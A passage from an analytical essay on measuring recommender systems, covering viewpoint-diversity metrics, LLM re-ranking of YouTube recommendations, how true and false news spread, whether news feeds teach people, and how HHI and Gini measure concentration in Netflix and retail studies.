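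The label for alternative voices was cruder, because the program counted anyone it could not link to a Wikipedia page as a minority voice. A local shopkeeper would probably qualify, while a well-known minister from an ethnic minority would not. The team called this largely oversimplified. Better labels would have problems too, because programs that guess gender or ethnicity from names make systematic mistakes. Even a correct label doesn't show whether the article quotes the person or only what others say about them.

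Errors in viewpoint labels can make a one-sided feed look more balanced. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of articles correctly on each side of the bike lane debate. The evenly split supply still appears 50/50, because the mistakes cancel out. The 80/20 recommendations appear 68/32, and their score falls from 0.27 to 0.16. If the classifier is worse at recognising one side, the score could be too high or too low. A sample of articles labelled by people from both sides would help to estimate the size of the error.

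### Informfully and the problem of quotas

Heitz, Li and colleagues (2025) released *Informfully Recommenders*, an open-source toolkit that labels articles, runs recommenders, re-ranks their results, and calculates the five RADio measures alongside traditional ones such as ILD and the Gini coefficient. It can also send the resulting lists to an app for tests with real readers.

Editors can give the toolkit a target distribution. In the team's tests, the target for each list of 20 articles was three that mentioned governing parties, three that mentioned the opposition, three that mentioned both, three that mentioned other parties and eight that mentioned no party. The tests had a similar target for positive and negative tone.

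The team tested many methods on news data in Danish, English and German. The table shows some of the Danish results. LSTUR is a neural news recommender. D-RDW follows chains of links between readers and articles to find candidates, then selects from them to meet the target. Accuracy is the probability that a method scores an article the reader clicked higher than one the reader did not click, so 0.5 is chance level. The team calculated RADio without rank weights.

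| Method | Representation | ILD by party | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTUR | 0.372 | 0.343 | 0.610 | 0.564 |
| LSTUR, re-ranked to meet the target | 0.546 | 0.789 | 0.612 | – |
| LSTUR, re-ranked after a simulated user's clicks | 0.743 | 0.350 | 0.667 | – |
| D-RDW | 0.556 | 0.789 | 0.394 | 0.554 |
| Random | 0.366 | 0.346 | 0.705 | 0.500 |

The repeated 0.789 follows from the target. Twenty articles form 190 pairs, and with four groups of three and one of eight, 150 of those pairs combine articles from different groups. Dividing 150 by 190 gives 0.789. The score confirms that the methods filled the quotas, but it is not independent evidence that the lists are good. On the English data, another re-ranker reached a higher ILD of 0.842 by giving each of the five groups four articles, which misses the editors' target.

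The representation score is more problematic. *D-RDW* (2025), the paper on that method, explains that the supply does not mention parties equally, so the team wanted the recommendations to diverge from it. Heitz, Li and colleagues therefore treat a higher score as better, with 1.0 as the best achievable value. But the lists that match the party target score about 0.55, while the third row scores 0.743 with a party mix far from the target. A developer who pushed the score towards 1.0 would move away from what the editors had asked for. Comparing the recommendations with the target itself and aiming for zero, as the 2020 version of representation did, would avoid this conflict.

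The same caution applies to the team's statement that another method, PLD, gave the most exposure to minority positions. PLD had the lowest alternative voices score on the Danish data, 0.038, which shows that its lists were close to the supply, not that minorities appeared in them more often.

D-RDW's low fragmentation is a better result because the quotas do not guarantee it, and D-RDW lost little accuracy on the Danish data. On the English data it lost much more, scoring 0.511, barely above chance, compared with 0.626 for the best neural recommender. Heitz and colleagues did not recalculate accuracy after re-ranking, so the effect of quotas on an existing recommender's accuracy is unknown. All of these tests used past data, and the team says studies with real users are still needed.

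### Language models as re-rankers

A language model can judge both the topic and the argument of an article, so it may be able to follow a goal that would be hard to express as a quota. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on YouTube recommendations. The data came from earlier work, in which automated accounts replayed US adults' viewing histories, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022, and saved up to 30 sidebar recommendations after each video.

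The team kept 9,848 overlapping sessions, from 97 people, in which at least half of the ten most recent videos were about politics or society. They gave three models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8) short summaries of the videos in the viewer's history and of the recommended videos. In one prompt, they asked only for recommendations that fitted the viewer's history. In the other, they also asked for a wider range of topics and political views and told the model to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down.

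The main results cover sessions in which the viewer had been watching right-leaning videos. Except in the last row, each figure is the probability that a video of the given kind ranks above a video not of that kind, so 0.5 means no preference. Each range gives the lowest and highest values across the three models.

| Measure | YouTube's order | Fit the history | Fit the history, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
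| Matches the viewer's main topics | 0.51 | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Shares the viewer's political side | 0.50 | 0.59 to 0.71 | Lower than in the previous column by 0.13 to 0.24 |
| Is conspiratorial or extreme | 0.48 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.24 to 0.43 |
| Change in political entropy of the top ten | – | −0.17 to −0.26 | −0.05 to +0.05 |

Asking the models only for a good fit made the recommendations more relevant but less politically diverse. Two of the three models also ranked conspiratorial or extreme videos higher than YouTube did, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not differ significantly from YouTube. With the longer prompt, every model ranked such videos lower than YouTube did and still matched viewers' topics slightly better. Although this prompt included an instruction to diversify, it only reversed the loss of political diversity caused by the other prompt and did not make the top ten more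 diverse than YouTube's.

Topic and political side usually go together, so the team built artificial sessions to separate them. A viewer's history covered one topic from one side, and the models could promote either the same topic from the opposing side or other topics from the viewer's side. On abortion and immigration, they mostly promoted the same topic. On elections, where the topic overlaps with many others, they leaned more towards the viewer's side. When all the videos were on the same topic, every re-ranker favoured those that shared the viewer's politics, a bias that a rule widening the range of topics would not address.

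The political labels agreed closely with people's judgements, with a correlation of 0.92. The labels for conspiratorial or extreme content were much less reliable. Two human annotators agreed at only 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 38% of the videos the classifier flagged were false alarms when compared with the final human labels. GPT-4o-mini was both the classifier and one of the re-rankers, so its re-ranking results may partly reflect its agreement with itself. The other two models provide a useful check because they did not label the videos, and both responded strongly to the longer prompt.

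Entropy is also an incomplete measure of political range. Ghasemian and colleagues sorted videos into five groups from far left to far right. A list split evenly between the centre and the moderate right has the same entropy as one split evenly between the two extremes. Reporting the share of videos in each group would distinguish the two lists.

### Exposure and opinion

No viewer saw the re-ranked lists, so the YouTube study cannot show whether people would have watched the added videos or what they would have thought of them. Ana may scroll past an article against the bike lane, or read it and become more convinced that its author is wrong. In the Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, reducing the amount of like-minded content people saw did not measurably change their attitudes. Ghasemian and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which changing how much partisan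 hostility people saw did alter affective polarization. The tone of political posts may therefore affect polarization more than the balance of viewpoints does.

Diverse news can serve purposes other than changing minds, however. In the deliberative model, it should help people understand the other side's reasons, and in the participatory model, it should help them know what is being decided. Ana could read the shopkeeper's case and understand for the first time how the bike lane would hurt deliveries, yet support it as firmly as before. A survey could detect this effect by asking her to explain the main objection to the plan, but not by asking only about her attitudes, which would not have changed.

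## Measuring whether knowledge spreads

Ana can learn the shopkeeper's case against the bike lane only if a reporter writes about it, the app shows her the article and she takes it in. Exposure records cover only whether the app showed her the article. They don't measure whether she remembered anything, or whether reporters will still find such articles worth writing next year. An evaluator therefore needs separate measures of supply, reach and learning.

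Measures of whether knowledge spreads are the least developed in the evaluation of recommender systems. Reach is clearly defined, but much of the research covers posts that people share with one another, not posts that a ranker selects. Political scientists have long used knowledge tests, but few experiments combine one with a change of ranker. Supply has no standard measure.

### How many people, how soon and which ones

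If $n(t)$ people out of a population of $N$ have seen a piece of accurate information by time $t$, the share reached and the time to reach a share $s$ are

$$R(t) = \frac{n(t)}{N} \qquad\qquad T_s = \text{the earliest } t \text{ at which } R(t) \ge s$$

The gap between two groups is the difference between their shares at the same time. The table adds to the invented figures for the news app's stories about the council vote. Half the users often read about politics, and the other half rarely do.

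| Measure | Newest first | New ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Users reached before the vote | 60% | 40% |
| Time to reach 30% of users | 20 hours | 6 hours |
| Time to reach 50% of users | 45 hours | Never |
| Reach among frequent politics readers | 70% | 65% |
| Reach among other users | 50% | 15% |
| Gap | 20 points | 50 points |

The new ranker is much faster at first because it finds the interested readers quickly, but then it runs out of them. Averaging $T_{50}$ over many stories while leaving out those that never reached half of users would exclude the cases in which the ranker failed. Reporting the share reached by a deadline, such as the date of the vote, avoids this. The result also depends on the choice of $N$. If only half of the city's residents use the app, the story reaches 40% of users with the new ranker but only 20% of residents.

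### The shape of a sharing chain

Outside researchers rarely have exposure records, so they often reconstruct who reposted a message from whom. Two messages can reach the same number of people in very different ways. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) proposed a measure of the difference. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of people in a sharing chain, where $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between persons $i$ and $j$:

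$$\nu = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} d_{ij}$$

Suppose a reporter posts the date of the council vote and four people repost it. In a broadcast, all four repost it directly from the reporter. In a relay, each person reposts it from the one before. Either way, five people form ten pairs:

| | Broadcast | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs one step apart | 4 | 4 |
| Pairs two steps apart | 6 | 3 |
| Pairs three steps apart | 0 | 2 |
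| Pairs four steps apart | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of distances | 16 | 20 |
| Structural virality | 1.6 | 2.0 |

For $n$ people, a broadcast scores $2 - 2/n$ and a relay scores $(n+1)/3$. The gap grows with $n$, so the measure separates the two shapes far better in large chains than in small ones. With 100 people, the scores are 1.98 and 33.7. A broadcast to a million people still scores just under 2.

Depth, the number of steps from the author to the furthest person, is simpler than structural virality but easier to distort, because a single long chain of shares can give a huge broadcast a large depth. Averaging everyone's distance from the author fixes that problem, but the average is misleadingly high when a message passes through a long line of people before a celebrity broadcasts it. Structural virality also produces some odd results, such as a high score for two broadcasts joined by a long path.

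*Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) points out that the score also doesn't depend on who started the chain. If a football club reposts the reporter and three fans repost the club, the score is 1.6, the same as for the reporter's own broadcast. To find out whether local reporters can reach an audience without help from a large account, an evaluator would have to count direct reposts separately.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to about a billion Twitter events from July 2011 to June 2012, each beginning when someone posted a link to a news story, video, image or petition. Structural virality was typically low regardless of the event's size, which suggests that popularity depended mostly on the size of the largest single broadcast. These events predate Twitter's ranked timeline, so they provide little evidence about rankers. A ranked feed can also show a post to thousands of strangers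 without a single repost, leaving a sharing chain of one person. The reporter's post about the bike lane reached Ana this way.

### Comparing true and false news

The best-known study of this kind is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). It covers about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017, all of which spread claims that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. False claims spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False claims were also 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers controlled for differences between the accounts that first posted them.

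The figures count only people who posted or retweeted a claim, not those who only read it. The comparison of speed can include only chains that reached 1,500 people, and true claims rarely got past 1,000. The sample also leaves out ordinary true news that no fact-checker had reason to investigate.

Findings about depth and breadth have a further problem, because large chains tend to be deeper and broader than small ones. For example, chains of ten people might have an average depth of 3 and chains of 100 people an average depth of 6, whether the claim being shared is true or false. If 10% of the chains for true claims and 40% of the chains for false claims are large, the average depth is 3.3 for true claims and 4.2 for false ones. False claims then seem to spread deeper, even though true and false chains of the same size have the same average depth.

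In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) compared true and false chains of the same size and found that nearly all the differences in shape disappeared. Videos, images, news and petitions still differed from one another after matching, so the method does not erase every contrast. The results are consistent with true and false news spreading in much the same way, except that each person who sees a false claim is more likely to pass it on.

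Ugander concludes in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* that demoting large accounts or flagging long chains would slow true and false news equally. I think this is overstated for long chains. No true claim in Vosoughi and colleagues' data spread deeper than ten steps, so a warning beyond that depth would have affected only false or mixed claims. Depth is a clue to falsehood in that data because it correlates with size, and the same rule would probably flag many true stories among ordinary news.

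Comparing sharing chains of equal size is appropriate for studying how a message spreads, but it can't show differences in how many people messages reach, because matching on size removes those differences.

### Testing what people learn

Changing people's exposure to information may not change their beliefs. An experiment published in July 2026 cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for three months among more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users. It had no measurable effect on belief in false claims, even among the people who had already seen the most misinformation, according to AdNews in *STUDY: Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (2026).

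Adding good information may work better. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025) reports an experiment with Instagram and WhatsApp users recruited in France and Germany in March 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each person either two news accounts, such as France Info, or two accounts about subjects such as cooking, film or art, and asked them to follow the accounts for two weeks with notifications on. The preregistered analysis covers 3,395 people who completed surveys before and after.

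In the first survey, participants answered three multiple-choice questions on current affairs, including the date of the next European election. In the second, they answered the same three questions, plus four new ones about events since the first survey. They also said whether they had heard various true and false news stories and rated how true each seemed. Belief accuracy is the difference between the ratings for true and false stories.

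| Outcome | Effect of following news | Effect in SD | Effect among people who fully complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct quiz answers | +0.12 | 0.07 | +0.21 |
| True stories heard of | +0.14 | 0.08 | +0.25 |
| False stories heard of | Not significant | 0.03 | Not significant |
| Belief accuracy | +0.70 | 0.06 | +1.04 |
| Feeling informed | Not significant | 0.01 | – |

An effect of 0.12 means one extra correct answer for every eight people, or a gain of about 1.7 percentage points on a seven-question quiz. That would fall short of the three points in the news app's specification, so two weeks of following news, with notifications, might not meet such a threshold. A simple two-group experiment would need about 3,200 people per group to detect an effect of 0.07 SD reliably. Altay and colleagues needed fewer people because they tested each person twice, though the lower end of their 95% confidence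 interval was only 0.01 SD.

Participants learned something without feeling better informed. An evaluator who asked people only whether they felt informed would have missed the gain.

### How knowledge tests go wrong

Guessing can raise quiz scores without any gain in knowledge. Each quiz question had six possible answers and a "don't know" option, so a blind guess is right one time in six. Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups know an answer. If everyone else in the first group guesses, but only half of the others in the second group do, the groups score 41.7% and 35.8%. A feed that made people more confident could produce this six-point difference without teaching them anything, so the evaluator should also compare the number of "don't know" answers.

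People also sometimes say they have heard news that was made up. Altay and colleagues invented a story about a Brazilian system for monitoring forests, and 14.2% of participants said they had read or heard it. The researchers used these answers to adjust for such false reports. Asking the same questions again has another weakness, because someone who didn't know the election date in the first survey may look it up afterwards. New questions avoid this, but they have to be about equally hard for every group.

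A measure of belief accuracy can rise just because people become more credulous. The second survey contained seven true and four false stories. If the score is the sum of ratings for true stories minus the sum for false ones, a person who rates every story one point more believable gains three points. If the score uses averages instead, the same person gains nothing. The published effect of 0.70 points, or 0.06 SD, appears to use sums, because 0.70 points would be much more than 0.06 SD if it used averages. Credulity probably doesn't explain the result, because belief in true stories rose but belief in false ones did not. Reporting belief in true and false stories separately, as the paper does, is the best protection against this problem.

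A person can also know the date of a vote without understanding what it would change. Altay and colleagues acknowledge that their quiz did not measure understanding. To measure it for the bike lane plan, an evaluator could ask people to explain in their own words how the plan would affect deliveries. Reviewers who don't know which feed each person used could then mark the answers.

### What the experiment says about rankers

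Altay and colleagues changed which accounts people followed but did not change how a ranker ordered posts. People who followed the news accounts without turning on notifications showed no significant gains. Notifications arrive outside the feed, so much of the learning may not have involved the ranker. On TikTok, where the main feed gives little priority to followed accounts, people might follow a news outlet and never see its posts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can learn from news on social media, but only weak evidence that they would learn more with a different ranker. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which did test different rankers on real users, found no effect on news knowledge.

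Survey findings are often more negative. In 18 Western countries, Van Aelst and colleagues (2026) found that getting news from social media and messaging apps was typically associated with less political knowledge and more misperceptions. But people who rely on these sources may have known less about politics to begin with. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, used repeated surveys and records of online activity, which make it possible to compare people with themselves over time. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in Americans' ability to tell true claims from false ones.

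I give the field experiment more weight on whether news teaches people, because random assignment made the groups comparable. It should count only once, because *News Informs and Boosts Discernment* (2025) probably draws on the same people. That paper is presented as a replication of earlier survey work, but like the field experiment, it has 3,395 participants in France and Germany.

### Whether anyone keeps producing it

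All these experiments take the supply of posts as given. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a November commentary in the *HKS Misinformation Review*, Clementson (2026) argues that a ranker also changes the supply. It rewards some messages with attention, people who post learn which messages spread, and the set of messages available to everyone changes over time. Clementson calls this a selection environment. A ranker could therefore do serious damage even if experiments find that it barely changes its users' opinions.

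An ordinary A/B test would miss such damage. Suppose local reporters publish 100 carefully checked stories a week when the app introduces its new ranker. A year later they publish only 60 a week, because quick, angry posts bring them more readers. Users who stayed on the newest-first feed for comparison also have only those 60 stories to see, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the drop in supply.

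*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, July 2026) supports the first step of the argument, that rankers distribute rewards very differently, with a simulation. In it, 1,000 users posted, commented and reacted for 30 days on a network in which a few accounts had many connections. Each feed had up to 12 posts, none older than 36 hours. Users picked a post from the feed at random, so no post was better than another. Feeds that favoured followed accounts gave those accounts up to 60% of the places.

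| Ranker | Posts shown to anyone | Creators shown to anyone | Gini coefficient for creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first, all accounts | 38.5% | 99.6% | 0.32 |
| Most popular, all accounts | 1.8% | 29.2% | 0.85 |
| Collaborative filtering | 99.4% | 100% | 0.26 |
| Newest first, favouring followed accounts | 93.1% | About 100% | 0.37 |
| Most popular, favouring followed accounts | 74.3% | About 100% | 0.73 |

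When the ranker promoted the most popular posts from the whole platform, the number of connections a creator had made little difference. A post's popularity in its first two hours had a correlation of 0.98 with its later exposure. Since reactions were random, early luck determined which posts people saw, and a careful correction had no better chance of being seen than a rumour. When the ranker also favoured followed accounts, more posts circulated, but the best-connected creators gained the most. The share of all users who saw their posts was up to about 40 percentage points higher than when the feed favoured followed accounts but put the newest posts first.

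An audit would therefore be wrong to attribute a large account's reach entirely to the ranker or entirely to the account's followers. The exact figures shouldn't carry over to real platforms. In simulations with up to 10,000 users, the popularity feed that favoured followed accounts became much more like the platform-wide one. Collaborative filtering also looks unusually fair here because random reactions produced no lasting favourites for it to promote.

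The simulated creators never changed what they posted, so the study cannot test whether producers learn from the rewards. A platform could test this by randomising producers instead of users. For six months, it could give extra exposure to the carefully checked stories of randomly chosen reporters and treat other reporters as before. If Clementson is right, such stories should make up a larger share of what the chosen reporters write. The evaluator would have to count stories when reporters publish them, because the extra exposure would raise counts of what users see even if nobody wrote anything different.

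Past changes to rankers allow an easier test. X's published weight for a reply was much lower in August 2026 than in 2023. If posters learn from the ranker, posts written to provoke replies should have declined on X relative to the same people's posts elsewhere. But X may have changed the weight it actually uses at another time, and posters also learn from likes and replies on feeds without a ranker. If which posts got attention clearly changed but what people wrote did not, that would count against the argument.

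Neither test would fully capture producers who give up. On X, where Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed demotes traditional media, an outlet might leave or cut its reporting staff instead of changing its style. To measure that, an evaluator could introduce a ranker in randomly chosen cities and count working reporters and checked stories after a year or two. The trial would need many cities, because one newspaper closing for unrelated reasons could hide the effect in a small trial.

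## Measuring how concentrated attention and sales become

A local outlet can lose readers while an app's total readership grows, if the app's ranker sends more people to a few large outlets. Evaluators look for this by measuring concentration, which is the share of total exposure, viewing or sales that goes to the items or producers that get the most. Three measures are common, and on the same data one can show concentration rising while another shows it falling.

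### HHI, Gini and top-k share

Give each of $N$ items a share $s_i$ of the total, so that the shares add up to 1. The top-k share is the sum of the $k$ largest shares. The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares, and the Gini coefficient adds up the differences between all pairs of items:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_{i} s_i^2 \qquad\qquad G = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |s_i - s_j|$$

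HHI is 1 when one item has the entire share and $1/N$ when all $N$ items have equal shares. Its reciprocal is easier to picture because it gives the number of equally popular items that would produce the same HHI. Some authors express the shares as percentages, which turns an HHI of 0.30 into 3,000.

Suppose a shop sells four lamps, which make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its sales. HHI is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.30, the same as for 3.3 equally popular lamps. The differences between the six pairs add up to 1.0. The formula counts each pair twice, so Gini is 2.0 divided by 8, or 0.25. The shop then adds four lamps that nobody buys:

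| Measure | Four lamps | Eight lamps, four unsold |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of the top two lamps | 70% | 70% |
| Share of the top quarter of lamps | 40% | 70% |
| Gini | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Gini has more than doubled even though nobody has changed what they buy. In general, if a catalogue grows from $n$ to $m$ items and the new ones sell nothing, Gini rises from $G$ to $1 - \frac{n}{m}(1-G)$. A shop that listed 7,000 lamps and sold only these four would have a Gini of 0.9996. A difference in Gini between two services with catalogues of different sizes is therefore weak evidence that their users behave differently, and so is a change in one service's Gini after it expands its catalogue.

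Leaving out unsold items causes a different error. If buyers of the 10% lamp switch to the 20% lamp, the shares become 40%, 30%, 30% and zero. Gini rises to 0.30 across all four lamps, but an evaluator who drops the unsold lamp gets 0.07 and concludes that sales have become more equal. The comparison should use the same list of items throughout, including items that sell nothing.

HHI avoids these problems, but small sellers barely affect it. If a hundred sellers each have 0.1% of sales, together they hold a tenth of the market but add only 0.0001 to HHI.

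### Choices that change the answer

The evaluator has to decide whether to calculate shares by item or by owner. Suppose one company makes the lamps with 40% and 10% of sales, and another makes the other two, so each company has half of the sales. Switching from lamps to companies raises HHI from 0.30 to 0.50 but lowers Gini from 0.25 to zero. Item shares are more relevant to the variety people buy, and owner shares are more relevant to the power a company has.

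Concentration can also differ between exposures and purchases. If the shop showed each lamp 1,000 times, exposure would have a Gini of zero, and any inequality in sales would come from how people responded. The sales measure should include purchases wherever they begin, because recommendations may affect what people choose in other parts of the shop. Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, a field experiment on Spotify, found evidence that personalised recommendations affected what people streamed from parts of the app that the experiment had not directly changed.

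Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. Suppose a lamp is sold in only one shop, where it makes up 40% of lamp sales. If that shop sells a tenth of all lamps, the lamp has 4% of the whole market, but it may have 100% of a narrower market if it is the only one that works outdoors. The market should include whatever buyers would accept as a substitute.

Sales and attention usually look less concentrated over a longer period if the hits keep changing. If one song gets every play on Monday and another gets the same number on Tuesday, HHI is 1 on each day and 0.50 over both. Short periods also include fewer purchases, which can make shares look unequal by chance. When 100 equally popular items receive 100 purchases in total, the Gini coefficient averages about 0.52, compared with about 0.06 for 10,000 purchases. Two groups in an experiment therefore need similar numbers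 of purchases for their Gini coefficients to be comparable.

The choice of baseline can reverse the result, because a ranker may concentrate sales more than a site with no recommendations does but less than a best-seller list does.

### Netflix with a different ranker

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026) estimates what people would watch if Netflix replaced its ranker. It uses viewing data from about two million US users over 35 days in February and March 2025, when they could choose from about 7,000 films and series.

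In their demand model, each user picks one title a day or watches nothing on Netflix. The appeal of title $j$ to user $i$ on day $t$ is

$$u_{ijt} = A_{it}B_j^{\top} + \sum_r \beta_{jr}\,\mathbb{1}\{j \in C_{irt}\} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $B_j$ is a set of characteristics the model learns for the title, and $A_{it}$ describes the user's current tastes, estimated from what the user has watched. The term $\beta_{jr}$ is a bonus for appearing in the set of recommendations $C_{irt}$, where $r$ is the banner at the top of the home page, the top 25 places or the top 100. The last term is random. The higher a title's appeal compared with the alternatives, the more likely the user is to pick it.

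The bonus is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway. But Netflix's ranker also varies its recommendations at random so that Netflix can learn more about users, and Zielnicki and colleagues used this variation to estimate the bonus. They assumed that after accounting for the information the ranker had about a user, the remaining differences in recommendations were effectively random.

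The researchers checked the model against a five-week Netflix experiment with eight treatment groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix showed titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, more often and some other titles less often. The researchers calculated how much of the viewing lost by the demoted titles moved to each of the other titles and how much left Netflix altogether. They had fitted the model only to the control group, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results.

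They then used the model to simulate three replacements for the current ranker. Engagement here is the probability that a user watches anything on a given day.

| Replacement | Engagement | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Matrix factorization is an older form of collaborative filtering that describes each user and title with a short list of numbers and recommends the closest matches. Netflix used such a system around 2015.

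With the popularity ranker, the number of equally popular titles that would produce the same HHI falls by 30%, but Gini hardly changes. Most of the 7,000 titles probably get very little viewing under any ranker, which would keep Gini close to its maximum. The paper gives only percentage changes, so readers cannot check this. Gini can also stay the same when gains at the top and bottom come from the middle. If the lamps' shares changed from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to 50% for one lamp and 16.7% for each of the others, HHI would rise from 0.30 to 0.33 and Gini would stay at 0.25.

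Zielnicki and colleagues suggest that matrix factorization makes viewing more unequal among the leading titles. The figures do not show this, because the Gini formula covers the whole catalogue. A top-10 or top-100 share would have been useful.

The study also estimated which titles gain from recommendations. Recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that the user watches it. But users to whom Netflix chooses to recommend a title are far more than three times as likely to watch it as an average user who doesn't see it recommended. Of that difference, 51.3% arises because the chosen users were already more likely to watch the title, 41.9% because they respond more strongly to the recommendation, and 6.8% from the effect a recommendation has on any user. The extra response was largest for moderately popular titles, which is evidence against the idea, popularised by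 Chris Anderson in *The Long Tail*, that recommenders mainly help niche products.

The experiment supports the model's predictions for changes of the size that Netflix routinely tests. Replacing the whole ranker is a much larger change, so the table's figures are less certain than the correlation of 0.86 might suggest. The matrix factorization system was also a basic, untuned version, and a better one might have lost less than 4% of engagement. But the researchers expect that users would trust poor recommendations less, which would make the real losses larger.

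Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth, Guy Aridor, was a paid contractor. They make no precise claim about consumer welfare because the model estimates what people choose, not how much they benefit.

### Why recommendations might concentrate sales

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, showed how concentration can arise even when a recommender begins with no favourite. Their simplest model has two products, white and black, and a series of customers with similar tastes. Without advice, a customer buys white with probability $p$. The system recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and the customer accepts with probability $r$. The chance that the next customer buys white is therefore

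$$p(1-r) + r \ \text{ if white is ahead} \qquad\qquad p(1-r) \ \text{ if black is ahead}$$

If $p$ is 0.7 and $r$ is 0.5, these chances are 0.85 and 0.35, and white's share eventually settles at one of them. With only two products, the Gini coefficient is the distance between white's share and one half.

| Outcome | How often | White's share | Gini | Purchases that differ from the customer's own choice |
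|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | 70% | 0.20 | 0% |
| White stays ahead | 73% | 85% | 0.35 | 15% |
| Black stays ahead | 27% | 35% | 0.15 | 35% |

On average, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.20 to about 0.30. A few early purchases can make the black product the lasting best seller, even though most customers would have chosen the white one.

Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 customers and 50 products, in which customers knew about only some of the products. A recommendation permanently made a customer aware of a product and temporarily made the customer more likely to buy it. These are the average results of 1,000 runs:

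| What customers see | Gini |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.72 |
| Collaborative filtering that discounts popular products | 0.74 |
| Ordinary collaborative filtering | 0.81 |
| The five best sellers | 0.85 |

Even the version that gave popular products less weight raised concentration in 83% of runs. The average customer in that version bought a wider range of products than before (1.83 different ones instead of 1.67), but the products customers discovered were ones that other people already bought, so diversity fell across customers as a whole.

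### A test on a retailer's website

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed an experiment on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. For two weeks in August 2013, the retailer randomly assigned visitors to see no recommendations, products viewed by people with similar browsing histories, or products bought by people with similar purchase histories. The data cover 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. The group without recommendations was more than six times the size of either other group, so Lee and Hosanagar repeatedly drew smaller samples from it to make the comparison fair.

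Both the purchase-based and view-based recommendations raised the Gini coefficient for page views and for purchases, and the purchase-based system had the larger effect. It raised the leading product subcategory's share of purchases from 2.2% to 5.6% and the top five's share from 10.0% to 14.5%. Within the retailer's 16 broad departments, such as toys and groceries, the purchase-based system significantly increased the concentration of purchases in seven and the view-based system in four, and neither significantly reduced it in any. The effects were stronger when the researchers counted individual products instead of subcategories.

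The experiment gives little evidence on individual diversity. Most buyers bought a single item, and anyone who buys one item from a large catalogue has a Gini coefficient close to 1, whatever the item is. The average was about 0.998 in all three groups. However, customers who saw purchase-based recommendations were more likely to buy from several subcategories, which suggests that they explored more, though they tended to explore the same subcategories as one another.

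Niche products may have lost sales as well as market share in Lee and Hosanagar's study, although the study concludes that their absolute sales rose. With the purchase-based system, purchases per visitor rose by 5%, while the share going to the top quarter of subcategories rose from 81.5% to 84.0%. Together, these figures imply that combined sales in the other three-quarters fell by about 9%. The two analyses may have sampled or ranked the subcategories differently, but small sellers still have reason to doubt that growth in total sales made up for their lost share.

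### Why the findings differ

The Netflix study appears to show that recommendations spread consumption out, while the retail experiment shows the opposite. Much of the conflict comes from the baselines. Zielnicki and colleagues did not simulate Netflix without recommendations, so random titles are the closest match to the retailer's control group. Their figures can be turned around to show the effect of moving to Netflix's current ranker:

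| Previous ranker | Change in HHI after switching to the current one |
|---|---|
| Random titles | +2.6% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −30% |
| Matrix factorization | −27% |

Netflix's ranker is slightly more concentrated than random recommendations and much less concentrated than a popularity list. Fleder and Hosanagar's collaborative filters also fall between those two.

The type of ranker probably explains some of the remaining difference. The retailer used a standard collaborative-filtering design from 2001. In the Netflix model, matrix factorization, another collaborative-filtering method, produces an HHI 41% higher than random titles do. Newer rankers may concentrate choices less because they are better at matching people with moderately popular titles. The settings also differ, because a Netflix subscriber can try an unfamiliar film at no extra cost, while a shopper has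 to pay for an unfamiliar lamp.

The retail experiment is the stronger evidence for how collaborative filtering affects sales because it compared random groups of real customers. But it covers one shop for two weeks and cannot show how much more concentrated sales would become as the system retrained on sales it had influenced. The Netflix study is more relevant to a modern streaming service, but its estimates of concentration come entirely from a model.

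### Which brands language models recommend

People can also ask a chatbot what to buy. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) measured how often GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro named 50 brands in five industries. Each system received 250 questions, such as which payment processor an online shop should use, five times in February and five times in September. The September tests were added to the original June study.

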